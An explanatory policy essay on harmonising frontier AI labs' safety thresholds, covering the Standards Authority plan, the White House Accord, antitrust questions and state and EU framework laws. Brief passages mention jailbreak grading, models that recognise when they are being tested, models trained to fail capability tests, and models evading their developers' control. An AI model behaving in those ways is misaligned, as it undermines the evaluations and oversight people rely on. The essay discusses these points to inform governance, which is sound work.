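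When the evidence is poor, labs already treat a model as if it had crossed the threshold until they can show that it has not. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 for its threshold on help with known chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 had reached its High level in biology, but applied the High safeguards anyway. It took the same approach to cyberattacks in its August 2026 announcement about Astra.

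This approach puts the burden of proof on the developer, and it works even if nobody can run a 500-person trial. But it assigns the same level to a model that testers have seen helping a novice and a model that they merely failed to clear. Once every new model is at that level, the threshold no longer distinguishes between them.

A vague threshold makes this worse. In April 2026, as Anterola and colleagues recount, Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether a model passed its threshold for known weapons. It also said that many existing models already gave significant help under a literal reading of its threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic did not conclude that those models had crossed the threshold. It said the literal reading missed the risk it cared about and that it would probably change the wording. Anthropic may well have been right about the risk, but a company has a lot of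 freedom if it can either take precautions or reinterpret the threshold.

A common rule could reduce that freedom by requiring each lab to report one of three findings: the model has crossed the threshold, the lab cannot rule out that it has, or the lab has shown that the model is below the threshold by an agreed margin. The first two findings could require the same safeguards, but outsiders would know whether the lab had confirmed that the model crossed the threshold or had only been unable to rule it out.

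### One scale for every model

The most ambitious way to make thresholds consistent is to use a single hazard scale. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes that US government agencies define hazard levels and the safeguards required at each, modeled on nuclear hazard categories and laboratory biosafety levels. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months.

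Such a scale would be easy to understand, and a lab could not escape a level by writing its own definition. But an AI model is harder to classify than a pathogen. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that a frontier system's capabilities depend on its context, its prompts and the tools connected to it. The agencies would have to classify a model together with its tools, and reclassify it when the tools changed. They would also need a separate level for each danger, since a model may be very good at hacking and poor at biology. Six months is probably enough time to write the levels down, but not to find good measurements for all of them.

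The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has drafted a much narrower scale of this type for *jailbreaks*, techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, it grades each jailbreak from zero to three on four criteria, including how much it adds to an attacker's abilities and how easy it is to discover. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then. A jailbreak scores zero for added ability if it offers nothing beyond existing models and tools. That baseline will change, so the same grade will mean something different in 2028. A changing baseline is reasonable for deciding which flaws to fix first, but it would be a serious fault in a danger threshold, as it is when companies measure their risk against their rivals' models.

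### A common limit on expected harm

Labs could instead keep their own thresholds but agree on how much harm their models may add. Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm from each type of attack as follows:

*attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success*

The calculation subtracts the harm that would occur without AI from the harm expected with it, then adds up the differences. It multiplies the total by a factor for how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access and lower for restricted access, and it can be higher for published weights. One limit can therefore fit companies with very different customers.

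Their example for cyberattacks starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. To keep the increase below $1 billion, a company would have to limit effective access to about 1.5 per cent of what public release would allow.

These figures are much less reliable than the method. The attack volumes and release factors are the paper's own assumptions, and the $500 billion could be anything from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The $1 billion comes from California's definition of a catastrophic risk, which concerns a single incident, while the $68 billion is a yearly total made up largely of small crimes. The calculation also leaves out AI that helps defenders. Nearly $50 billion of the added harm comes from phishing and similar everyday crime,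 where defensive AI may help most. If defenders stopped all of that, about $18 billion would remain, so the conclusion that unrestricted access exceeds the limit can hold despite large errors in the figures. However, the conclusion about access for vetted customers changes with the assumptions.

The method does not yet produce a number for biological weapons. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that nobody knows how many people would try one, how often they would succeed or how many people they would kill. A relative measure such as uplift cannot replace those figures. Suppose an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of planning an attack correctly and a one in 1,000 chance of completing all the physical work. A model that makes the planning certain to succeed doubles his overall chance from one in 2,000 to one in 1,000. This meets the twofold rule, although he would still almost always fail. Whether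 society should accept that increase depends on the unknown numbers of attempts and deaths.

Anterola and colleagues therefore decline to propose a working biological threshold. They want experts to estimate a model's effect on each stage of an attack, especially the stages where physical obstacles and the need for hands-on skill still stop people. They also warn that automated laboratories and biological design tools are already weakening those obstacles.

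### Common tests and mutual recognition

Labs could run the same tests and still apply their own thresholds to the results. Their verdicts would still differ, but outsiders could see whether two labs disagreed about the model or about how much danger to accept. Anterola and colleagues add a common minimum threshold, which any lab may tighten.

The proposed test for cyberattacks is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete all 32 steps with a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. The budget has to be fixed because models do better the longer they run, and tests so far show no point where the improvement stops.

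In April 2026, this common minimum would have required stronger safeguards for both OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten runs, and Mythos Preview in six of ten. OpenAI classified its model as High and introduced safeguards, but Anthropic's model crossed no threshold because Anthropic's framework had none for cyberattacks.

The proposed rule has a statistical flaw that lets one lucky run decide the result. Anterola and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but with the type of interval they chose, a single success always puts it there. The rule is also likely to miss a real capability, since a model that succeeds one time in ten will fail all ten runs about 35 per cent of the time. More runs and a required number of successes would mostly fix both problems.

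A common minimum may also be very weak. For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues looked for a threshold that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all implicitly accepted, and arrived at AI progress at five times its normal rate for at least three months. That gives 15 months of progress in three, or 12 extra months. Anthropic's threshold of a doubled rate also gives 12 extra months, but over a year. Anthropic could therefore reach its own threshold without reaching the common one, and it said in November that it had reached its own. If other labs adopted only the minimum, they would have no duty to act at the point where Anthropic believes the danger begins.

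Mutual recognition would require less agreement in advance. One lab or government would accept another's finding instead of repeating the work, as aviation authorities do with some of each other's safety certificates. But somebody would first have to establish which levels are equivalent. Anterola and colleagues find that the three companies' lower biological thresholds describe roughly the same danger, though they caution that the match is only in the wording. Google DeepMind has no counterpart to the higher biological levels. If labs recognised each other's findings when the levels weren't equivalent, a model cleared under the weakest framework could be accepted by everyone.

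Common tests with a minimum threshold seem to be the best approach to cyberattack risk, because a usable test exists. For biology, labs could agree now on how to run and report their trials, and treat a model as dangerous if they cannot rule out the danger. The expected-harm calculation is more useful for exposing assumptions than for deciding whether to release a model.

### The case against uniformity

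If every lab used the same list of dangers, they would all miss any danger left off it. OpenAI had a threshold to apply when Astra turned out to be exceptionally good at hacking, but would not have had one if all the labs had standardised on Anthropic's current list. Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* treats the differences between frameworks as evidence of how companies choose which risks to prioritise, and a single list would remove that evidence. A single test can also miss dangers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area despite doing badly on general tests.

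Supporters of a common minimum can reply that it still allows companies to run other tests, but a company with a limited testing budget will pay for the compulsory ones first. A better reply is to make the rule require varied testing, for example by having a second team use its own methods to test each model.

A lab that knows the test questions might also train its model to fail them, and the model may remain just as dangerous. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests publishing the thresholds and keeping the tests secret. US export controls have long worked this way. The government published the encryption strength or processor performance at which the rules applied, so that companies knew their obligations, but kept its assessment methods classified. However, secret tests are harder for outsiders to check, and they do not solve evaluation awareness,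 because a model may recognise that it is being tested even if it has never seen the questions.

The most serious objection is that labs could settle on a bad standard too early and find it hard to change. Tests quickly become outdated. Anterola and colleagues reject one well-known set of hacking problems because the best models already solve about 93 per cent of it, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its long-form biology questions no longer distinguish between models. No model had completed the 32-step network attack before 2026, but by April of that year one could do it more than half the time. Even a threshold based on computing power, which is much easier to measure, may need very frequent updates as training becomes more efficient, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

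Labs could agree on a series of increasingly serious thresholds, so that the next one is ready when models pass the last. Anterola and colleagues sketch such a series for cyberattacks, from helping with multi-step attacks, to finding new flaws independently, to breaking into well-defended systems without human help. The European code of practice, as quoted by METR, similarly requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

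Labs can also standardise the testing practices that are unlikely to go out of date. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish problems on which scientists have not reached a consensus from those where the right practice is known but companies have failed to follow it. Scientists have not agreed on how much biological uplift makes a model too dangerous, so any number chosen now should have an expiry date. Labs can publish the uncertainty in their results, fix the computing budget in advance and report how often the model cheated before that number is settled.

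## Can the labs set common standards by themselves?

The labs can write common standards without anyone's permission, and they have had an organisation to do this since 2023. But they cannot force a company to follow those standards, and antitrust law limits what they may promise one another.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, in July 2023. In their joint announcement, *Frontier Model Forum* (Google), they said it would advance technical evaluations and build a public library of solutions to support industry standards. The Forum also promotes research and information sharing.

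It has done useful technical work, such as the draft scale for jailbreaks and the paper on biological thresholds. But it only advises its members, and each of the four founders still describes the danger from biological weapons differently.

### From Hassabis's proposal to a Standards Authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger body, backed by the US government, to set standards for testing frontier models. He thought it could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members. He compared it to FINRA, the self-regulator of US brokers, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). CNN traced the later talks between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to this proposal, according to Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs'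 safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). Hassabis stepped down from running Google's AI work in August and now plans to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

The three companies at first wanted federal oversight too. The White House drafted an executive order, but it failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed new AI regulation. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

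The labs decided to go ahead alone. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in late September that they hoped to launch a body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

According to 李, the Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents and accredit auditors. It would also specify how labs should carry out the promises they have already made, which could do the most for consistency. For example, the Authority could decide how long a hired team must fail to break a company's filters before the company may call them robust.

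The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some members doubted it had the resources to test increasingly complex models. If both bodies tested models, they would have to agree on who tests what, or a lab could quote whichever result it preferred.

The candidates to lead the Authority included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. ETV Bharat reported that the companies had approached both. The group was also considering Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg for senior posts. Possible scientific advisers were Paul Christiano, who helped develop the idea of safety frameworks, and Beth Barnes, the head of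 METR. METR assesses the labs' models, so if Barnes took the post, the Authority would need to keep her out of decisions about accrediting METR.

The companies had not decided who could join, and they had not made public who would pay for the Authority or what it could do to a member that broke the rules. 李 reported that the first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open-source models, though the Authority's standards might cover them later if their models became capable enough.

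Nearly all these details come from The Information's unnamed sources. OpenAI has confirmed that it was working with the other two companies on a standards body. None of the three appears to have announced a launch by early December 2026, so the Authority is best treated as a plan.

### The White House Accord

In the meantime, the companies have made one joint commitment to the government. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon have safety frameworks but did not sign.

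The Accord has four parts. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force set dates for these parts.

| Part of the Accord | What each company promises | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and make sure models don't hack into systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
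| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Have an independent party assess whether the controls work as intended | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the controls and receive reports from the teams and auditors | "Aim" to hold a meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027 |

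The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", the phrase in the headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In December, Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still carried a description of it as nonbinding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes no common auditor or single testing method.

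The outside auditor's job amounts to a compliance audit, not an *adequacy assessment*, which would determine whether the controls, if they worked, would keep the risk acceptably low. Suppose Larkspur holds back any model that doubles novices' success in the laboratory, while its rival Pennant holds back only models that triple it. Both could pass their audits even though Pennant would release models that Larkspur considers dangerous.

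The Accord could still lead to common standards, because the companies promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They also accept that it may make sense to put the four steps into law later, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the Accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

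Ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, made similar promises in November, when they joined Canada, France and four other countries in the Paris call for AI safety and security. They promised to develop and follow common technical standards, allow some independent testing and shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit reported that Google and Meta had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. OpenAI and Anthropic have now joined the Standards Authority plan, the Accord and the Paris call, while Meta has joined only the Accord. If each group writes its own standards, the labs could end up with several sets of standards instead of one.

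### How FINRA differs

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that regulates brokerage firms. Federal law requires almost every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join it. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine, suspend or expel them. An expelled firm generally has to stop dealing with the public.

FINRA also answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC approves most changes to FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties and can discipline FINRA itself. This oversight protects the public from a lenient self-regulator and gives small brokers some protection against rules that suit the large ones.

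| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as planned in September 2026 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers | Undecided, with no law to require it | Voluntary |
| Rules | One rulebook | Common standards planned | Each company designs its own controls |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not set out | None |
| Government oversight | The SEC | None | A task force meets the companies but has no legal power to enforce the Accord |

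The labs' plan resembles FINRA in that it would create common rules, but it lacks compulsory membership and a government agency above it. Nobody has said whether it could punish members. Hassabis's original proposal was closer to FINRA because he wanted government backing.

The labs could create some of the missing power by contract. Members could agree in advance to pay fines, for example, and a court would probably enforce a properly written agreement. But a lab facing a large fine could leave and keep selling its models. Expulsion would hurt a lab only if customers, insurers or cloud providers refused to deal with companies outside the Authority.

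An industry body may not need FINRA's legal powers if someone else can penalize bad conduct. American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The institute cannot close a plant, but its ratings can affect what an operator pays for insurance, and operators know that a federal regulator can close the plant if self-regulation fails. AI labs currently have no such regulator behind their plan, so they would have to find another outside party to enforce it.

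### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A lab may slow down on its own, but agreeing with a competitor to do so creates legal risk. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, almost automatically, and weigh the benefits of others against the harm to competition.

If Larkspur discovers a new jailbreak and warns Pennant, the antitrust risk is low. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), stated that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats if they did not also share prices, output or business plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* regards that statement as a useful model for AI.

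If the two companies run the same test for dangerous capabilities and each decides alone what to do with the result, this should usually be lawful too. The legal risk rises if they use the test to keep a competitor out. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* notes that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a rival's model gets past it. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Radiant Burners* (1961). A gas association had refused its seal of approval to a company's burner, and gas suppliers would not provide gas for it. The Court let the company sue.

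Agreeing on a release date is legally riskier. If Larkspur and Pennant agree that neither will release a model before June, they have stopped competing to be first. The risk would be lower if each independently decided to wait until its own model had passed a published test, even if both models happened to come out in June.

The greatest risk comes from an agreed slowdown, such as a promise by both companies to halve the computing power they use for training, because its whole purpose is to limit what they produce. The companies would argue that they were protecting the public, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). The society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Court would not let it argue that competition itself was the danger. A court might treat a short pause for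 a specific safety problem differently, but a lab that relied on this would be taking a considerable risk.

This explains most of the disagreement between Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei, whose September essay called on the industry to slow down, wrote that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said the companies needed no waiver to coordinate on safety and cited the airline industry as a precedent, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. The talks he described appeared to concern safety cooperation and not an agreement to slow or halt development, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reported, so he and Amodei can both be right.

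OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company would not wait for a waiver. Four consumers have since sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including those of Amodei and Altman. The consumers may struggle to prove their case, because saying in public that everyone should slow down is not the same as agreeing to do it. But even a weak case is expensive to defend, and a plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can recover three times the loss.

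Federal officials have shown little interest in an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the FTC, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests and compared them to "moat digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads antitrust enforcement at the Department of Justice, suggested that existing law could allow labs to cooperate on safety and offered to meet any lab with concerns. Jonathan Kanter, who used to hold that job, agreed that legitimate safety work needs no exemption.

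The labs could ask the department for a business review, in which officials state whether they intend to challenge a planned project. This would reassure the labs about the government, but they would need a statute to stop private lawsuits like the one by the four consumers. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Bloomberg reported in September, citing one person, that Congress's annual defence bill now included it. As described, the exemption would protect Larkspur when it warns Pennant about a jailbreak, which is already fairly safe legally, but not when the two agree to slow down.

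Better guidance would also help. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether an agreed slowdown counted as ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the demand for an antitrust exemption a ruse and argue that safety talks can go ahead without one. They seem right about most forms of cooperation, including most of what the Standards Authority would do. An agreed slowdown is harder without an exemption, but Congress could set the limit itself instead of exempting the labs. Companies that obey a federal limit are not conspiring, and antitrust law allows them to lobby for one together.

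### Who objects, and why

Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards. ETV Bharat describes Meta's position as decentralised, with each company responsible for the safety of its own products. The Accord fits this view well, since it begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Zuckerberg signed it and called it a significant positive step.

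He has a point, because three competitors have no obvious right to decide how Meta should test its models. But individual responsibility works badly for catastrophes. A company that helped cause a pandemic could not pay for the damage, so the prospect of paying gives it too little reason to be careful. People outside the company would also bear most of the harm, despite having no say in its precautions.

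Smaller developers worry that the largest labs will write rules that only the largest labs can afford to follow. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports this criticism and cites Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere. Cohere has since signed the Paris call, so it presumably doesn't object to common standards as such and cares more about who writes them.

Defenders of common standards usually say that they would apply only to the most capable models, sparing smaller companies the cost. A smaller company that later built such a model would have to meet rules that its competitors had written without it. 李 reports that some people in the industry have this fear about the Standards Authority, especially for open-source developers. The founders could reduce it by giving smaller companies votes on the rules and letting them appeal to an independent body. Brokers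 already have this protection through the SEC, so leaving out the government makes the Authority quicker to launch but harder for the founders' competitors to trust.

If the labs agree to compete less, as the four plaintiffs allege, customers may get worse products later. The public may also wrongly believe that AI has been made safe if the labs agree only on weak standards. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools. She wants common measurements, a way to tell the relevant outsiders about failed safety checks, and a duty to fix what the evaluators find.

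The labs could provide some of this themselves. They could agree on the measurements, and each could sign a contract that lets its evaluators report a failed check directly to CAISI. It is harder for the labs to force one of their number to fix a model by themselves. If Pennant failed a check and refused to fix its model, the Standards Authority could perhaps fine or expel it, but Pennant could still sell the model.

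## What do existing laws require of these frameworks?

Pennant could ignore an industry body and keep selling its model, but ignoring a court would be risky. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to have a safety framework, and the European Union (EU) regulates the same companies under its AI Act. The state laws require each company to write its own safety rules, publish them and follow them. The EU also sets some conditions that those rules must meet.

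### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The main duties apply to a *large frontier developer*, which has trained, or started to train, such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

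A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects: capability thresholds, safeguards, review before release or extensive internal use, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, incident response, internal governance, the risks of internal use, updates to the framework, and the incorporation of national, international and industry standards. The law does not prescribe an approach to any of them, so the developer describes whatever capability thresholds it uses.

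The law defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack that a criminal directs step by step may therefore fall outside the definition, even if it causes more than $1 billion in damage. The definition also excludes risks from information that people could get in a similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind, so a company can't use this exclusion just because a rival's chatbot provides the same information.

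The developer does not have to hire an auditor, but it must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

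If a large developer breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or makes a misleading statement about its risks, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation.

This makes a strict promise legally riskier to publish than a lax one. In Larkspur's trial, thirteen of thirty volunteers succeeded with L3 and five of thirty without it, so L3 multiplied the success rate by 2.6. That is above Larkspur's threshold of 2 but below Pennant's of 3. If both companies released a model with that result and no further safeguards, Larkspur would break the law and Pennant would not.

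Supporters of the law can reply that it lets everyone see that Pennant is lax and bars Pennant from misleading people about it. Larkspur can also no longer drop its promise quietly. These are real gains, but they depend on customers, journalists or legislators noticing the difference and caring about it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of SB 53, including the ten subjects, but requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each one. The company must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining, or learning enough to reasonably believe, that one has occurred. California allows 15 days from discovery. Both states require a company to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an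 imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The larger difference is that New York gives the job to a regulator, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can write regulations and may consider further requirements to report or publish information. It could perhaps require every company to present its test results in the same format, which would make them much easier to compare. The Act does not clearly let it choose the thresholds.

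A large developer must also file a statement of its main owners and contacts with this office and pay a share of the office's costs. It may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. The Act does not make the filing depend on whether the model is safe, so the requirement is only a little like a licence.

Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement for an independent audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit as the main advance on the earlier laws, which rely on documents that developers write about themselves. SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an annual audit begin a year later.

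The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor can read the unredacted documents, although the developer may require the auditor to do so on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

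This is a compliance audit, so it would reveal whether a company had skipped a promised test without saying so, which an outsider could hardly discover from the company's own publications. It would not assess whether Pennant's threshold was too high. Illinois also requires developers to provide the summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format, which could help researchers compare them.

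All three states can fine only large developers for breaking these duties. A smaller company with a frontier model must still publish basic facts about the model and report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clauses do not cover it.

### California's rules for auditors

In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026 that regulate outside assessors of AI systems but do not require any developer to hire them.

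SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating *independent verification organizations*, or IVOs. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an IVO as an auditor with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so two IVOs could judge the same model differently. Senator Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill*, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". A developer might still want an audit because a court may consider one that meets the recognised standards as evidence in a lawsuit over harm, though the audit does not settle the case.

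SB 813 also requires the agency to convene working groups, including safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards. The states' framework laws don't require such groups. The working groups may eventually do more for consistency than the IVOs.

The companion law requires a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit from that date without registering. An auditor may not negotiate for a job with the company it is auditing, or take on an audit if its business ties would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. The first Illinois audits will begin a year before the registry is due.

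### The European Union

The AI Act covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk*, broadly the danger of large-scale harm in the EU, if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Act has no revenue threshold. The model's provider must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. These duties began on 2 August 2025.

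The Act states the duties in a few lines. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign still has the same duties and must show that it complies in another adequate way.

The Code's safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, Measure 4.1 of the Code, which METR reproduces, requires the signatory to define measurable tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The tiers may also use other metrics, such as risk estimates. The signatory may proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

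The condition about an unreached tier solves a problem that OpenAI now has. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached Critical, the top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for cyberattacks. A much more dangerous successor would therefore get the same rating. As a signatory, OpenAI needs a higher tier in either that framework or the separate document it wrote to meet legal requirements.

Signatories must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy of their framework. They must also send the office a report on each model before release and, with some exceptions, use independent outside evaluators. The deadlines for a first incident report run from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms.

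If a thief copied L3's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the Code would give Larkspur five days to report the theft. The three state laws generally would not require a report, because they count stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. A state might therefore learn of the theft too late for the warning to be of much use.

By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

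| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | IVO criteria due by 1 January 2028, registry by 1 January 2029 | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Main scope | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | AI auditors | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
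| Framework | Ten subjects, published | Same subjects, "in detail" | Same subjects as California | None | At least four named risks; full text goes to the AI Office |
| Thresholds | Company chooses | Company chooses | Company chooses | None | Company chooses, but they must be capability-based and measurable, with one not yet reached |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | None | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
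| Outside check | Company describes its own use of third parties | Same | Annual compliance audit | Voluntary | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty for the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Loss of IVO status or removal from the registry | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
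| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General, with an office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General, with the state's emergency management agency | Government Operations Agency | European Commission, through the AI Office |

### How much do these laws make frameworks alike?

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws "substantially harmonized". Its *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that together they amount to a de facto national standard, because developers will operate their models in those states and across the country. The laws are similar enough that a company can write one framework for all three states, at least until Congress decides whether federal law should displace them. But each state lets companies choose their own thresholds, so Pennant's can still differ from Larkspur's.

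So far only SB 53 and the European rules have been in force long enough to influence what companies write. The clearest sign of convergence is in the dangers they list. OpenAI's separate document on legal compliance has tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, which the Code requires the company to assess but its Preparedness Framework does not track. Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, two months after the Code appeared, although it may have done so for other reasons.

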